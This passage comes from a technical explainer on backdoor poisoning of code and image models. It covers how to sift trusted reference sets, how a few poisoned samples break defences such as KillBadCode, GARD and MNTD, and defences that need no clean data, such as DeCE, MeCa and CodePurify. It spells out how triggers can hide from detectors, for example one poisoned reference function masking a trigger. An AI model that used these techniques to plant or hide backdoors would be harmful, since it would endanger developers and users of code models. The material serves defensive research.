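| BadActs | 16.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| DAN | 21.1 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

In three of the eight tests, filtering made the data slightly worse. Even in the best result, 7.2% of the remaining samples were poisoned, so a randomly drawn reference set of 2,000 would contain about 144 poisoned samples.

Another drawback of BadActs and DAN is that both compare suspect samples with the model's normal activity on clean ones, so a developer with no clean code could not use them to find the first reference set.

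### When choosing at random is better

Zeng and colleagues tested five detectors as sifters, keeping the 100 least suspicious pictures in each class of CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of clean pictures among the 100 kept from the class under attack:

| Selector | Wrong labels only | Trigger, correct label | Other altered content, correct label | Trigger and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
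| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Closest to the average picture | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Closest to a picture reconstructed from the model | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Lowest spectral score | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Highest loss early in training | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Self-influence | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

Self-influence measures how much a training image affects the model's loss on that same image. Ten of the 20 results were worse than random choice, and every selector did worse than random on at least one attack.

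The zero means that all 100 pictures were poisoned. That selector uses a model trained on the suspect data to find the pictures that best match a typical member of the class. The model had presumably learned the trigger as typical, so the poisoned pictures matched best.

Selecting by early loss has a different weakness. Models often learn backdoored pictures quickly, so this method keeps pictures that still have a high loss early in training. But mislabelled pictures also have a high loss. In a later test where a fifth of all pictures had random wrong labels, about 90% of the pictures the method kept were mislabelled.

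### How Meta-Sift works

Meta-Sift, the sifter Zeng and colleagues propose, assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data. In the tea example, a model that has never seen the prankster's functions would describe them sensibly, so its loss on the answer "Makes tea" would be high. But if half of the prankster's functions were in the training data, the model would learn the backdoor and have a low loss on the other half.

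Meta-Sift therefore looks for the division of the data that makes this error as large as possible. Let B be the part used for training. The problem has two levels:

choose B to maximize Σ L(f(s; θ_B), y), over every pair (s, y) outside B

where θ_B minimizes Σ L(f(s; θ), y), over every pair (s, y) inside B

The inner level trains a model on B, and the outer level tests it on the rest of the data. B must contain more than half of the data, with the same number of samples from each class. The size requirement matters because, if most samples were poisoned, B could be the poisoned part and the clean samples would be the surprising ones.

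Trying every division is impossible. In the tea example, there are more than 10²⁴² ways to leave out 100 of the 10,100 functions, and each would require training a new model. Meta-Sift replaces the yes-or-no choice with a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each sample:

choose the weights to maximize Σ (1 − wᵢ) Lᵢ(θ_w), where θ_w minimizes Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on sample i. A sample with weight 1 counts fully in training and not at all in the test, and the reverse is true for weight 0. Weights can vary continuously between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can improve them with gradients.

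A small network with about 100 nodes sets each weight from the sample's loss, so the algorithm doesn't have to adjust thousands of weights separately. Training then takes two passes over the data:

1. In the first pass, the model trains on everything, with all weights at 1.
2. In the second pass, the algorithm makes a trial update to the model on each batch, using the current weights.
3. It measures how changing the weight network would affect the outer objective, and adjusts the network. To save time, it uses gradients from only some of the model's layers.
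4. It updates the model properly with the new weights and moves on to the next batch.

The paper describes the adjustment in step 3 as gradient descent, which would lower the quantity the method is meant to maximize. This is presumably a sign error.

Meta-Sift calls the resulting pair of networks a Sifter. The weights a Sifter gives to pictures depend partly on the order of the batches, so Meta-Sift trains five Sifters with different random seeds. Each one weights the pictures in a copy of the data in which every picture has been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. The developer averages the five weights for each picture and keeps the pictures with the highest averages in each class.

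Both the repetition and the random changes helped a lot. In one test, a single Sifter could select 1,550 pictures without including any poison, five could select 5,170, and ten could select 5,330. Without the random changes, the number fell to 280.

### Results on images

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of traffic signs, a set of faces and three small parts of ImageNet. It selected no poisoned pictures across 59 combinations of dataset and attack, each run three times. Each Sifter took 80 to 120 seconds to train, while some of the simpler selectors took more than an hour.

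This is a much better record than any of the simpler selectors had, but each combination is a smaller test than it seems. When an attack targets one class of CIFAR-10, all the poison is in that class, and only 100 of the 1,000 pictures come from it. Three runs without a mistake therefore cover only 300 pictures that could have been poisoned, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1%. The 59 combinations together provide stronger evidence.

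The sifted pictures also worked for repairing a model with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers. Neural Cleanse reduced attack success on the traffic signs from 97.4% to 16.4% using the sifted pictures, and to 18.8% using clean pictures chosen at random.

Meta-Sift did worse when it had to select more pictures. In one test with wrong labels, it could select about 4,000 of the traffic sign pictures, or 10% of the data, before poison appeared. When the labels were correct and the attack had changed the pictures, its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000.

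On CIFAR-10, the selection was still perfect with 40% of the samples poisoned. At 50%, which breaks the assumption of a clean majority, roughly 12% to 32% of the selected images in the affected classes were poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They disguised poisoned pictures so that a clean model, or Sifters they had already trained, would accept them. Newly trained Sifters still selected only clean pictures, but the disguise often ruined the attack. For a trigger in correctly labelled pictures, attack success fell from 100% to less than 10%. Only the attack that combined a trigger with wrong labels stayed consistently strong, at 89% and 92%, so the test against it is the best evidence that Meta-Sift can withstand an informed attacker. The team left open whether someone could design a better attack.

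### Would Meta-Sift work on code?

Zeng and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left other settings to future work. Defect detection is probably the code task closest to image classification, because every function has one of two labels. A false label could produce a high loss, much as it does for an image. Public vulnerability datasets also contain many accidental label errors, and Meta-Sift would probably reject some of those.

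Code completion is much less similar. It has no classes to balance, and the loss is an average over every token in a file. Suppose a file has 500 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and an attacker's changes raise the loss on ten of them from 1.0 to 3.0. The file's average rises only to 1.04, which ordinary variation between files would easily hide. A developer could look at the highest loss in each file instead, but rare names and unusual constants can also have high loss.

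Even a model trained on unpoisoned public code might not assign insecure code a low probability, because public code contains many insecure habits. This would make Improta's triggerless attack a hard test.

A clean majority in the whole corpus may also be too weak a condition for code. An attacker who publishes a new library may have written most of the code that uses it, so a model may have too few clean examples to learn how the library is normally used.

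The random changes to pictures would also need a replacement for code. Renaming variables or changing the layout could work, and might help by removing a trigger while leaving the attacker's label in place. Neither change would expose insecure code that has no trigger.

### The cost of choosing typical code

A sifter that favours code with a low loss will also reject legitimate code that is rare or complicated. The developer can do without most of the clean code, provided the sifter does not reject the same kinds every time.

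In the earlier sampling example, cryptography functions made up about 0.2% of the corpus, or four in a random sample of 2,000. If a sifter were ten times less likely to accept them than other code, the expected number would fall to 0.4, and there would be about a 67% chance that the reference set contained none.

Sifting each group separately prevents this, as Meta-Sift does with images by selecting them separately within each class. But the sifter can still remove most examples of a legitimate idiom within a group. In the same example, if 5% of cryptography functions use an idiom, a random sample of 100 of these functions has a 99% chance of including it. If the sifter rejects nine in ten functions with the idiom and accepts all the others, the chance falls to about 40% for a sample of 100 accepted functions.

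How much this matters depends on the defence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that unusually consistent pictures helped the repair methods reconstruct triggers more accurately. KillBadCode and fine-pruning would probably work less well, since both need a reference set that covers normal code well.

A developer can keep more variety in the reference set by drawing it at random from a wider pool, such as the best 5% of each group, instead of taking only the highest-ranked samples. They can then compare how often each library and language feature appears in the reference set and in the corpus, which doesn't require knowing which samples are poisoned.

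The selected samples still need human review, which is more useful if sifting has already removed most of the poison. For example, if reviewers catch half of the poisoned samples, cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1% before review raises the chance that all 2,000 samples end up clean from almost zero to 37%.

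## What a bad reference set costs

A reference set that has passed sifting and review may still contain a poisoned sample or two. This does little harm to some defences but ruins others. A clean set can also cause trouble if it lacks some kinds of code that are in the corpus.

### A few poisoned pictures

Before building Meta-Sift, Zeng and colleagues tested how five defences for image models cope with contamination. They ran each defence with a clean reference set, then with one that contained a known number of bad samples:

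| Defence | Bad samples | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | Poison caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD, which finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| I-BAU, which repairs models | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse, used as a repair | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
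| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

For MNTD, AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. MNTD's AUC of 62.78% means that it gives the clean model the higher score in over a third of such pairs.

Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that these defences deteriorate when less than 1% of the samples are poisoned, but they tested only I-BAU below that level. They also used only one level of contamination for each defence and give no error bars, so their table doesn't show where each one begins to fail.

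When the reference sets were drawn at random from contaminated training data, MNTD's AUC fell to between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing. After repair with I-BAU, attacks still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, about as often as with no repair. For Neural Cleanse, the range was 59% to 71%.

The frequency detector's results are less consistent. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a random set of 100 pictures contains about five poisoned ones, yet the detector caught 44.88% of the poison. That is poor, but far better than the 3.11% it caught from the same kind of attack with a single poisoned picture in the set. On four other attacks, it caught between 0.23% and 53.42%. The 3.11% result is good evidence that one poisoned picture can ruin this detector, but not that it always will.

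### Why some defences tolerate more

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some of the reference samples and train the model to ignore it. Any poisoned samples in the set teach the model the opposite. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer samples, so a small amount of poison can outweigh them. If a repair used 200 such samples, eight poisoned ones would be outnumbered 25 to 1. If it used 20, the ratio would be only 2.5 to 1. (These counts are invented.)

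EliBadCode would add its reconstructed trigger to about 440 functions for Devign. These might outnumber the poisoned samples by a fair margin, but its developers did not report testing this. Comparing the counts may also make the repair look more effective than it is, because the reconstructed trigger only approximates the real one in the poisoned samples.

MNTD fails for a different reason. It uses the reference set to train 256 clean models and 256 poisoned ones, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the set contains poison, all 256 "clean" models were trained on it and may have backdoors, so the classifier may learn from mislabeled examples.

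Zeng and colleagues don't explain why the frequency detector collapses. Presumably it learns what clean pictures look like from the reference set, so if some of those pictures contain the trigger, it learns to accept the trigger. MW-Net probably degrades less because its bad samples had random wrong labels, which pull the model in different directions, while an attacker's samples all pull in the same direction.

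A more recent repair method is far more fragile than any of these. The method in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs models that match pictures with text. It alters each clean picture in ways that strongly change the model's internal representation, then trains the model to represent the altered picture like the original. With 20,000 clean pictures, attack success after repair was 0.82%. One poisoned picture among them raised this to 19.03%, and two raised it to 68.68%. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the failure.

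This may happen because GARD relies on the original pictures. If an original contains the trigger, the model already represents it much like the attacker's target, and training then pulls the altered versions towards that target too.

Other methods can withstand much more contamination. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that checks inputs to a finished model. It makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records the loss on the new input and on each trusted sample. If the model processes two samples similarly, their losses should rise and fall together, so an input whose loss correlates poorly with those of the trusted samples is suspicious.

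In a test on images, putting the same trigger in 5% of the trusted samples lowered the detector's AUC only from 98.4% to 93.1%. Putting a different trigger in 1% of the samples had almost no effect.

Averaging probably protects this detector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an input with the trigger has a correlation of 0.1 with clean samples and 0.9 with poisoned ones, while an ordinary input averages 0.6. If 5% of the trusted set is poisoned, the triggered input's average rises from 0.10 to 0.14, still far below 0.6.

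GARD lost most of its effect when 0.01% of its reference set was poisoned, while the detector from Keenan and colleagues still worked at 5%. A developer therefore has to choose the defence before deciding how clean the set must be.

### How a trigger hides itself in code

Few researchers have tested how impure reference data affects defenses for code models. Yuan and colleagues did so for KillBadCode, which 0.5% poison disabled, and Aghakhani and colleagues did so for fine-pruning. Sun and colleagues varied the amount and origin of KillBadCode's clean code but not its purity.

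A toy calculation shows how KillBadCode can fail so completely. To keep it short, the model predicts each token from only the previous one instead of the previous three. The loss on a token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives that token, and the cross-entropy is the average loss.

Suppose a function has nine tokens, each with a loss of 2.00, so its cross-entropy (the average loss per token) is 2.00. An attacker then inserts "marmalade" after "int", which adds a tenth token and changes the loss of the token after it. The losses of the other eight tokens still add up to 16.

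In the clean reference code, "int" appears 200 times and "marmalade" never does. The model gives "marmalade" a probability of 0.001 and, having never seen what comes after it, gives the next token 0.01. Now add poisoned functions to the reference set, each with "int marmalade" followed by that same token:

| Poisoned reference functions | Cost of "marmalade" | Cost of next token | Cross-entropy | Suspicion score |
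|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −ln(0.001) = 6.91 | −ln(0.01) = 4.61 | (16 + 6.91 + 4.61)/10 = 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −ln(1/201) = 5.30 | −ln(1/1) = 0 | (16 + 5.30)/10 = 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | −ln(10/210) = 3.04 | −ln(10/10) = 0 | (16 + 3.04)/10 = 1.90 | 0 |

KillBadCode deletes the trigger, "marmalade", and scores it by how much the cross-entropy falls, in this case back to 2.00. With ten poisoned functions in the reference set, deleting the trigger makes the function look less natural, so the trigger scores nothing.

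If the corpus contains 100 such functions, the trigger's total falls from 75 with a clean reference set to 13 with one poisoned reference function and 0 with ten. KillBadCode selects the ten tokens with the highest totals, so a single poisoned reference function would hide "marmalade" if ten ordinary tokens had totals above 13. A real model would assign some probability to sequences it has never seen, so the total would fall less abruptly. But ten functions out of 2,000 is 0.5%, the level at which KillBadCode's recall collapsed.

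Even a clean reference set can hide a trigger if the trigger is a common token. Sun and colleagues tried a token that appears in 61.48% of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet. The code still looked natural, but the attack worked poorly because the token already occurred with many labels.

Poisoned reference samples can also distort a defence's detection threshold. *CodePurify* (2024), which finds and replaces suspicious parts of the input code, can tune its threshold on clean samples to limit false alarms. If some of those samples contain the trigger, a developer who loosens the threshold until they all pass will let the attack through too. The paper also gives a fixed threshold of 0.1, which avoids this risk and worked in nearly all of its experiments.

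*CLIBE* (2024) is more reassuring, although it deals with ordinary text. It concludes that its detector is generally insensitive to impure reference samples. The suspect model labels the reference samples itself, so a sample containing the trigger gets the attacker's label and stays out of the group where it would do harm. Like EliBadCode, the detector would be hard to apply to code completion.

No published attack appears to aim at a developer's trusted set of code. In the nearest equivalent, Zeng and colleagues tried to disguise poisoned pictures so that Meta-Sift would select them, but failed. Researchers often rule out such attacks by assuming that the trusted set is clean. *SCR* (2026), a detector for images, assumes that the developer has a small set of clean, labelled samples but doesn't know the trigger, the target or even whether there is any poison. The lack of attacks may therefore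 mean only that few people have looked for them.

### When the set is clean but incomplete

An incomplete reference set can cause false alarms on legitimate code. KillBadCode wrongly flagged about 3,400 of BigCloneBench's 89,200 clean samples in the one test where its clean reference code came from a different dataset, up from 2,230 with reference code from BigCloneBench itself. The increase is modest, but all the code was Java, and false alarms could rise much more in a corpus with many languages and frameworks.

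Sun and colleagues suggest a way to recover some of these samples. The developer trains a model on the data that KillBadCode keeps, then uses it to predict a label for each sample that KillBadCode flagged. If the prediction matches the original label, the sample goes back into the corpus. This reduced false positives on all four tasks but took extra time. It may work less well for rare code, because KillBadCode could have removed most of the examples the new model would learn from.

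The detector from Keenan and colleagues can flag unfamiliar pictures as well as poisoned ones. They count this as an advantage, but it could be a problem for a developer whose trusted set contains only Java, because the detector might also flag a legitimate Rust function as unfamiliar. According to their theory, a backdoor has to depend on parameter changes that barely affect the model's performance on clean data. A legitimate skill that the trusted set never uses could also depend on such changes.

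Repair with an incomplete set can also damage abilities that the set doesn't cover, but no study seems to have measured how much of its Python ability a code model loses after a repair with only Java. Schneider and colleagues found a related problem with images. With about 13 clean pictures for each of 1,000 classes, fine-pruning could disable only 0.1% of the filters in one layer before accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. If a set has no examples of some language, the repair could do more damage in that language, and a test in the covered languages wouldn't show it.

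The remaining cost is that a backdoor may survive in an area the set never exercises. Wang and colleagues measured something similar before testing GARD. They took two backdoored image models, one whose trigger covers the whole picture and one whose trigger is a small patch. They then altered 256 clean pictures, either slightly all over or by adding a patch, and measured how much more likely each model became to choose the attacker's class:

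| Change to the clean pictures | Model with whole-picture trigger | Model with patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Slight changes all over | +30.61 points | +0.11 points |
| Added patch | +0.03 points | +3.43 points |

A check that used only patches would have missed the whole-picture backdoor. Similarly, a reference set of payment code may never trigger a backdoor that depends on the idioms of a graphics library, although nobody seems to have tested this on code.

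A reference set that covers only the most sensitive code is also risky. Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned picture in each of 100 classes, then added poison to the other 900. Attack success on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. If the same can happen in code, poison elsewhere could cause a backdoor in login functions even if the reference set covers them thoroughly.

### Tests to run before relying on a set

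A developer can test a reference set before using it. With KillBadCode this is quick, since a full run took between 5 and 43 minutes in the experiments. Sun and colleagues found that recall stayed at 100% when they checked as few as 1,000 snippets from the poisoned dataset, so most tests can use a sample of the corpus. Testing how the defence handles very rare poison would take a larger sample.

The developer can split the reference set into two disjoint halves, run the defence with each and compare the results. Some variation is normal. When Sun and colleagues drew three random sets of clean code for code repair, the average false positive rates were 2.19%, 2.47% and 2.44%. A token that the defence flags with only one of the halves needs an explanation.

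This test works best when contamination is very light. A single poisoned function can be in only one half, but two have a 50% chance of being split, and ten will almost certainly be spread across both. The results from the two halves may then agree because both miss the same trigger. Splitting the set by project makes an attacker's samples more likely to stay in the same half. Each half of a 2,000-function set is also smaller than KillBadCode needs for its best results, so both may produce more false alarms than the full set would.

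The developer can also compare two independent sources, old snapshots and internal code, in the same way, but this comparison can't reveal poison in a library that both copied. If the sources differ on a token, searching the corpus for it usually helps distinguish a trigger from a newer library. A new library's name should appear in varied code with varied descriptions, unlike "marmalade", which always appears with tea.

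To test the defence, the developer can add a harmless marker to some functions in a copy of the corpus and count how many of those functions the defence catches. The markers should appear in every important language and framework, and at several frequencies. Ten different markers could fill KillBadCode's whole list, so it is better to test one kind at a time.

The same run shows how many ordinary functions the defence flags in each group, which directly tests whether the reference set is representative. Some of the flagged functions could contain real poison, so a person should check a few. High recall on the markers is only weak evidence that the defence catches other kinds of trigger.

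Finally, the developer deliberately contaminates a copy of the reference set by adding functions with the marker, then runs the defence again. Starting with one function and adding more shows how many it takes for recall to collapse. The GARD result is a good reason to start with one, and the frequency detector's uneven results are a reason to repeat each step with different functions.

This measures how much poison of that kind the defence can tolerate, not how much is already there. The developer has to compare that limit with the number of poisoned samples likely to remain after human review.

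All the altered copies must stay separate from the real set and corpus, and the developer should delete them afterwards.

### Accept, enlarge or reject

Suppose the company from the tea example wants to use KillBadCode with a set of 2,000 functions. From its human review, it estimates that an average of one poisoned function remains. It decides in advance what results it will accept, then runs the tests (all the results are invented):

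| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves | No unexplained differences | One difference, the name of a new library |
| Independent sources | No unexplained differences | Three differences, all from newer libraries |
| Markers caught | At least 95% in every group | 97% to 100% |
| Ordinary functions flagged | At most 10% in every group | 4% overall, but 31% of Rails login functions |
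| Deliberate contamination | Less than a 1% chance of reaching the breaking point | Recall above 95% with four poisoned functions, 40% with five |

If poisoned functions enter independently, with an average of one per set, the Poisson distribution gives about a 0.4% chance of five or more. So the set passes the contamination test.

The reference set fails on Rails, because KillBadCode would delete about 5,000 of the corpus's 16,000 Rails login functions. The company should therefore enlarge the set, perhaps with 200 more Rails login functions from its own reviewed projects. If these are as clean as the rest, the expected number of poisoned functions in the set rises from 1 to 1.1, and the chance of five or more rises to about 0.5%.

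The company then repeats all the tests. If KillBadCode now flags 8% of the Rails login functions and the other results have not worsened, the company can accept the set. If it still flags 25%, adding more clean code may not fix the problem, and the company could have people review the flagged Rails functions instead of deleting them automatically.

If the breaking point were two, the company should instead reject the set for KillBadCode and look for a purer source or a more tolerant defence, because an average of one poisoned function gives a 26% chance of two or more. It should also reject the set, at least for now, if the token that differed between the halves is "marmalade". Removing the function that contains it would not be enough, because the project it came from may have supplied other poison that the tests missed.

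Acceptance applies only to the defence the company tested. If it later wants to use the same 2,200 functions to repair a model, it has to find the breaking point again for that repair.

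## Defending without a trusted set

If every candidate set fails its tests, the developer can still train in a way that makes a backdoor harder to learn, or check each input to the finished model. Most of these methods still depend on something the developer has to trust, such as a labelled validation set, a threshold or another model, although papers often describe them as needing no clean data.

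### DeCE, a loss that discounts surprising answers

In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five code models on poisoned data and tested them after each epoch (one pass through the data). Quality on clean inputs stayed fairly level, while the backdoor's success rate started low and then jumped. On Lyra, a set of 1,600 descriptions paired with Python code, the success rate reached nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs. The team calls this early learning, meaning that a model learns the main patterns first and the trigger later.

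Image researchers have often found the opposite, that models learn backdoored pictures quickly. The two findings may be compatible, since the third epoch of 20 is still early and Lyra had only 80 poisoned samples.

Both the paper and its 2026 journal version attribute the jump to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which penalizes a model heavily for giving the training answer a low probability. DeCE softens that penalty:

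L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ y′ₜᵢ log p′ₜᵢ

p′ = αᵉ p + (1 − αᵉ) y′

y′ = (1 − ε) y + ε/V

T is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the vocabulary size and e is the epoch. For each token i at position t, p is the model's probability, and y is 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for all others. DeCE mixes some of the training answer into the model's prediction before computing the loss, and mixes in more with each epoch. The default α is 0.99. The third line applies label smoothing, which keeps the model learning. Training failed completely when ε was zero instead of the default 0.1.

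A model gives each token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes up the score of its own token, calculated from the formulas without label smoothing:

| Model's probability for the training answer | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.437 |
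| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.089 |

If the model gives "Makes tea" a probability of 0.001, DeCE pushes it toward that answer about 1/11 as strongly as cross-entropy does in the first epoch, and less than 1/100 as strongly in the tenth. Answers to which the model already gives a high probability have nearly their usual effect on training.

The first tests used models with 125 to 350 million parameters. The team poisoned 5% of Lyra, 5% of Pisces (a similar Java dataset) and 1% of Bugs2Fix. With ordinary training, attack success rates ranged from 4% to 99%. DeCE reduced them to zero in 43 of 45 tests and to 0.05% in the other two, and lowered BLEU by at most 3.7 points.

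Three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters gave similar results on Lyra. Attack success fell from between 90% and 99.5% to zero, and BLEU fell by less than one point. On a larger set of 15,800 samples, success fell from between 32% and 99% to at most 2.8%. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for this last test as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.)

One group of zeros is hard to explain. In a test on detecting badly designed code, the paper reports an attack success rate of exactly zero. The models were about 85% accurate on this test, so even one without a backdoor should sometimes give the attacker's label by mistake.

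DeCE also has limits that follow from its formula:

- The attacker's answers in the code-writing tests were an infinite loop and a database query that bypasses a login, which a sound model would rarely write. If the attacker wants an insecure habit that is common in public code, the model may already give it a probability of 0.1, and DeCE then removes only about half of the push by epoch 10.
- Correct but rare code is surprising too, so DeCE may slow the learning of unusual libraries.
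- All the tests fine-tuned a pretrained model. If that model already had the backdoor, the attacker's answer would not surprise it.
- The protection grows with each epoch, so it would be weak in pretraining that passes over the data only once.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues also discuss an attacker who responds by adding more poison, but they did not test one.

DeCE needs no clean training samples, but choosing α is harder without trusted data. In the experiments, a higher α raised both BLEU and attack success. The researchers could measure attack success because they had planted the triggers, whereas a developer can measure only BLEU. Models with the backdoor would score higher on a validation set drawn from the poisoned corpus, so the developer might choose an α that allows the model to learn the backdoor. The developer therefore needs a clean validation set, and can add a harmless trigger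 to a copy of the training data to see which values of α suppress it.

### MeCa, which makes the backdoor stronger first

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, take a less obvious approach. MeCa first trains a model that is good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, then uses it to find the poison:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Cover a random patch of each picture with a pattern designed to confuse the model, and measure how much the prediction changes.
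3. Treat the pictures whose predictions change most as clean. Train the model to get these wrong, and continue normal training on the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, treating more pictures as clean each time.
5. Keep the pictures that the resulting model misclassifies. These should be clean, because the model has forgotten the real task and remembers mainly the trigger.
6. Train a new model on the kept pictures. It can then relabel the rejected ones and learn from those as well.

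The method relies on poisoned images keeping their predicted label under perturbation more often than clean images do, since the trigger alone can determine the label. Pu and colleagues offer a proof of this only for the case where there are nearly as many poisoned samples as clean ones.

MeCa was tested only on images. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, it reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 74.45% to 0.33%, while accuracy fell from 85.81% to 84.29%. The success rate stayed at zero for the seven attacks tested with 10% to 20% poison. On CIFAR-10 without poison, MeCa lowered accuracy by just under two percentage points.

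On Imagenette, which has only 9,469 training images, average accuracy across five attacks fell from 94.14% to 70.20%. Pu and colleagues suggest that losing samples does more harm when the dataset is small. The seven other defences in the comparison had lower accuracy on Imagenette.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean pictures, one of those defences, left average attack success between 61% and 99% on the four datasets. MeCa did far better with no clean pictures. But every poisoned dataset had at least 5% poison, and at much lower rates the first model may not learn the backdoor well enough for the later steps to work.

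Adapting MeCa to code would take new research. A developer cannot cover part of a function with a faint pattern, and replacing tokens might remove the trigger. Step 5 also requires a clear right or wrong answer, which exists for defect detection but usually not for code completion.

Pu and colleagues used the same settings against every attack, and changing the share of pictures treated as clean had little effect. But a version for code would need new settings, and to choose them the developer would need planted triggers and a trusted test set, as with DeCE.

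### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer can also limit how many models a poisoned sample can affect. In deep partition aggregation, the developer splits the corpus into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each part, and takes the classifiers' most common answer.

Each poisoned sample affects only the model trained on its part. Suppose n₁ models vote for the winning label and n₂ for the runner-up. A corrupted model can at worst move one vote from the first to the second, narrowing the gap by two. If r parts contain poison, the answer cannot change as long as

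r < (n₁ − n₂)/2

If all 101 models agree, poisoning up to 50 parts of the training data cannot change the vote. If they split 80 to 21, the limit is 29 parts. This holds for any trigger, including one no detector would recognize, and requires no clean samples.

The guarantee is weak when poison is spread out. If the company from the tea example splits its 10,100 functions at random into 101 parts of 100, about 64 parts will contain at least one of the prankster's functions. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though one function in 100 may not be enough to create a backdoor.

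Splitting by repository works better. If all 100 poisoned functions came from three repositories, they could reach at most three parts. The developer should also put near-duplicates in the same part, so that copying a file into many repositories does not spread it across several parts.

For a small classifier, the main drawback is lower accuracy. Splitting Devign's training set into 11 parts gives each model about 1,990 functions, and a unanimous vote tolerates five poisoned parts. Splitting it into 101 parts would give each model only about 216 functions, probably too few to learn the task well.

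The method is much less practical for large generative models. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents in 250 different parts, the developer would need at least 501 models. At 13 billion parameters and two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 13 terabytes. Training them all need not take much more computing power than training one such model on the whole corpus, since each would see only 0.2% of the data. But each would be much worse, and generating each token would require running all 501.

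Voting on programs is also difficult because there are many correct ways to write one, so sound models will often disagree on details as minor as a variable name. Voting on one token at a time avoids this problem, but the guarantee then applies to each token separately, and an attacker may need to change only one token in a security setting.

The models must not share another source of poison. If all 101 start from the same downloaded encoder and that encoder has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

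### Checking code when somebody uses the model

The other approach leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to remove the trigger from each input. *CodePurify* does this in four steps:

1. Record the model's prediction and its confidence in it.
2. Mask each name in the code, in all the places where it appears, and then each statement. After each change, measure the confidence in the original prediction again.
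3. Check whether one name or statement accounts for most of the change. In clean code, many parts usually matter, whereas a trigger should stand out.
4. If one part stands out, have CodeBERT fill that gap with something ordinary, then run the model on the new version.

The score for part i is the absolute change in confidence, Iᵢ. To measure how evenly the scores are spread, CodePurify converts them into shares and computes their entropy:

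Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)

H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

Low entropy means that the change is concentrated in a few parts. If H is below a threshold, CodePurify treats the code as poisoned.

The paper recommends a threshold of 0.1 for developers with no clean samples to tune it on, but this threshold does not work with its formula. Confidence can change by at most 1, so with natural logarithms H is at least 0.58 for any code with two or more parts, and a threshold of 0.1 would never flag such code. The score also depends heavily on length. A clean function with five parts scores at most 1.61, while a poisoned one with ten parts scores at least 2.23. The experiments presumably used a different formula.

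The researchers tested CodePurify against four attacks on two models and three tasks, at two poisoning rates. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Task and model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.92 | 44.24 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.10 | 4.32 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100 | 17.98 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100 | 16.86 |
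| Code repair, CodeBERT | 99.53 | 2.39 |
| Code repair, CodeT5 | 98.97 | 2.56 |

On clean inputs, the average loss was at most 1.49 points of accuracy, or 0.15 BLEU points for code repair.

The second row looks too good, because it implies that CodeT5 recognized about 96% of the defective functions after purification, although its accuracy on clean code was only about 60%. CodePurify replaces the part of the code that affects the prediction most, which may often reverse the prediction whether or not that part was the trigger. The code repair results are more convincing, because a model without the backdoor would be unlikely to write the attacker's infinite loop.

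CodePurify assumes a correctly labelled validation set, and its experiments tuned the threshold on clean samples from sets of 2,732 to 10,000 examples. CodePurify also depends on CodeBERT, which was trained on public GitHub code, to fill the gaps.

*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler check called OSeqL. It removes one line of code at a time and looks for a line whose removal changes the model's prediction and shifts its confidence far more than removing the others does. A person then decides whether that line is a trigger. OSeqL needs no clean samples because it compares each function's lines only with one another.

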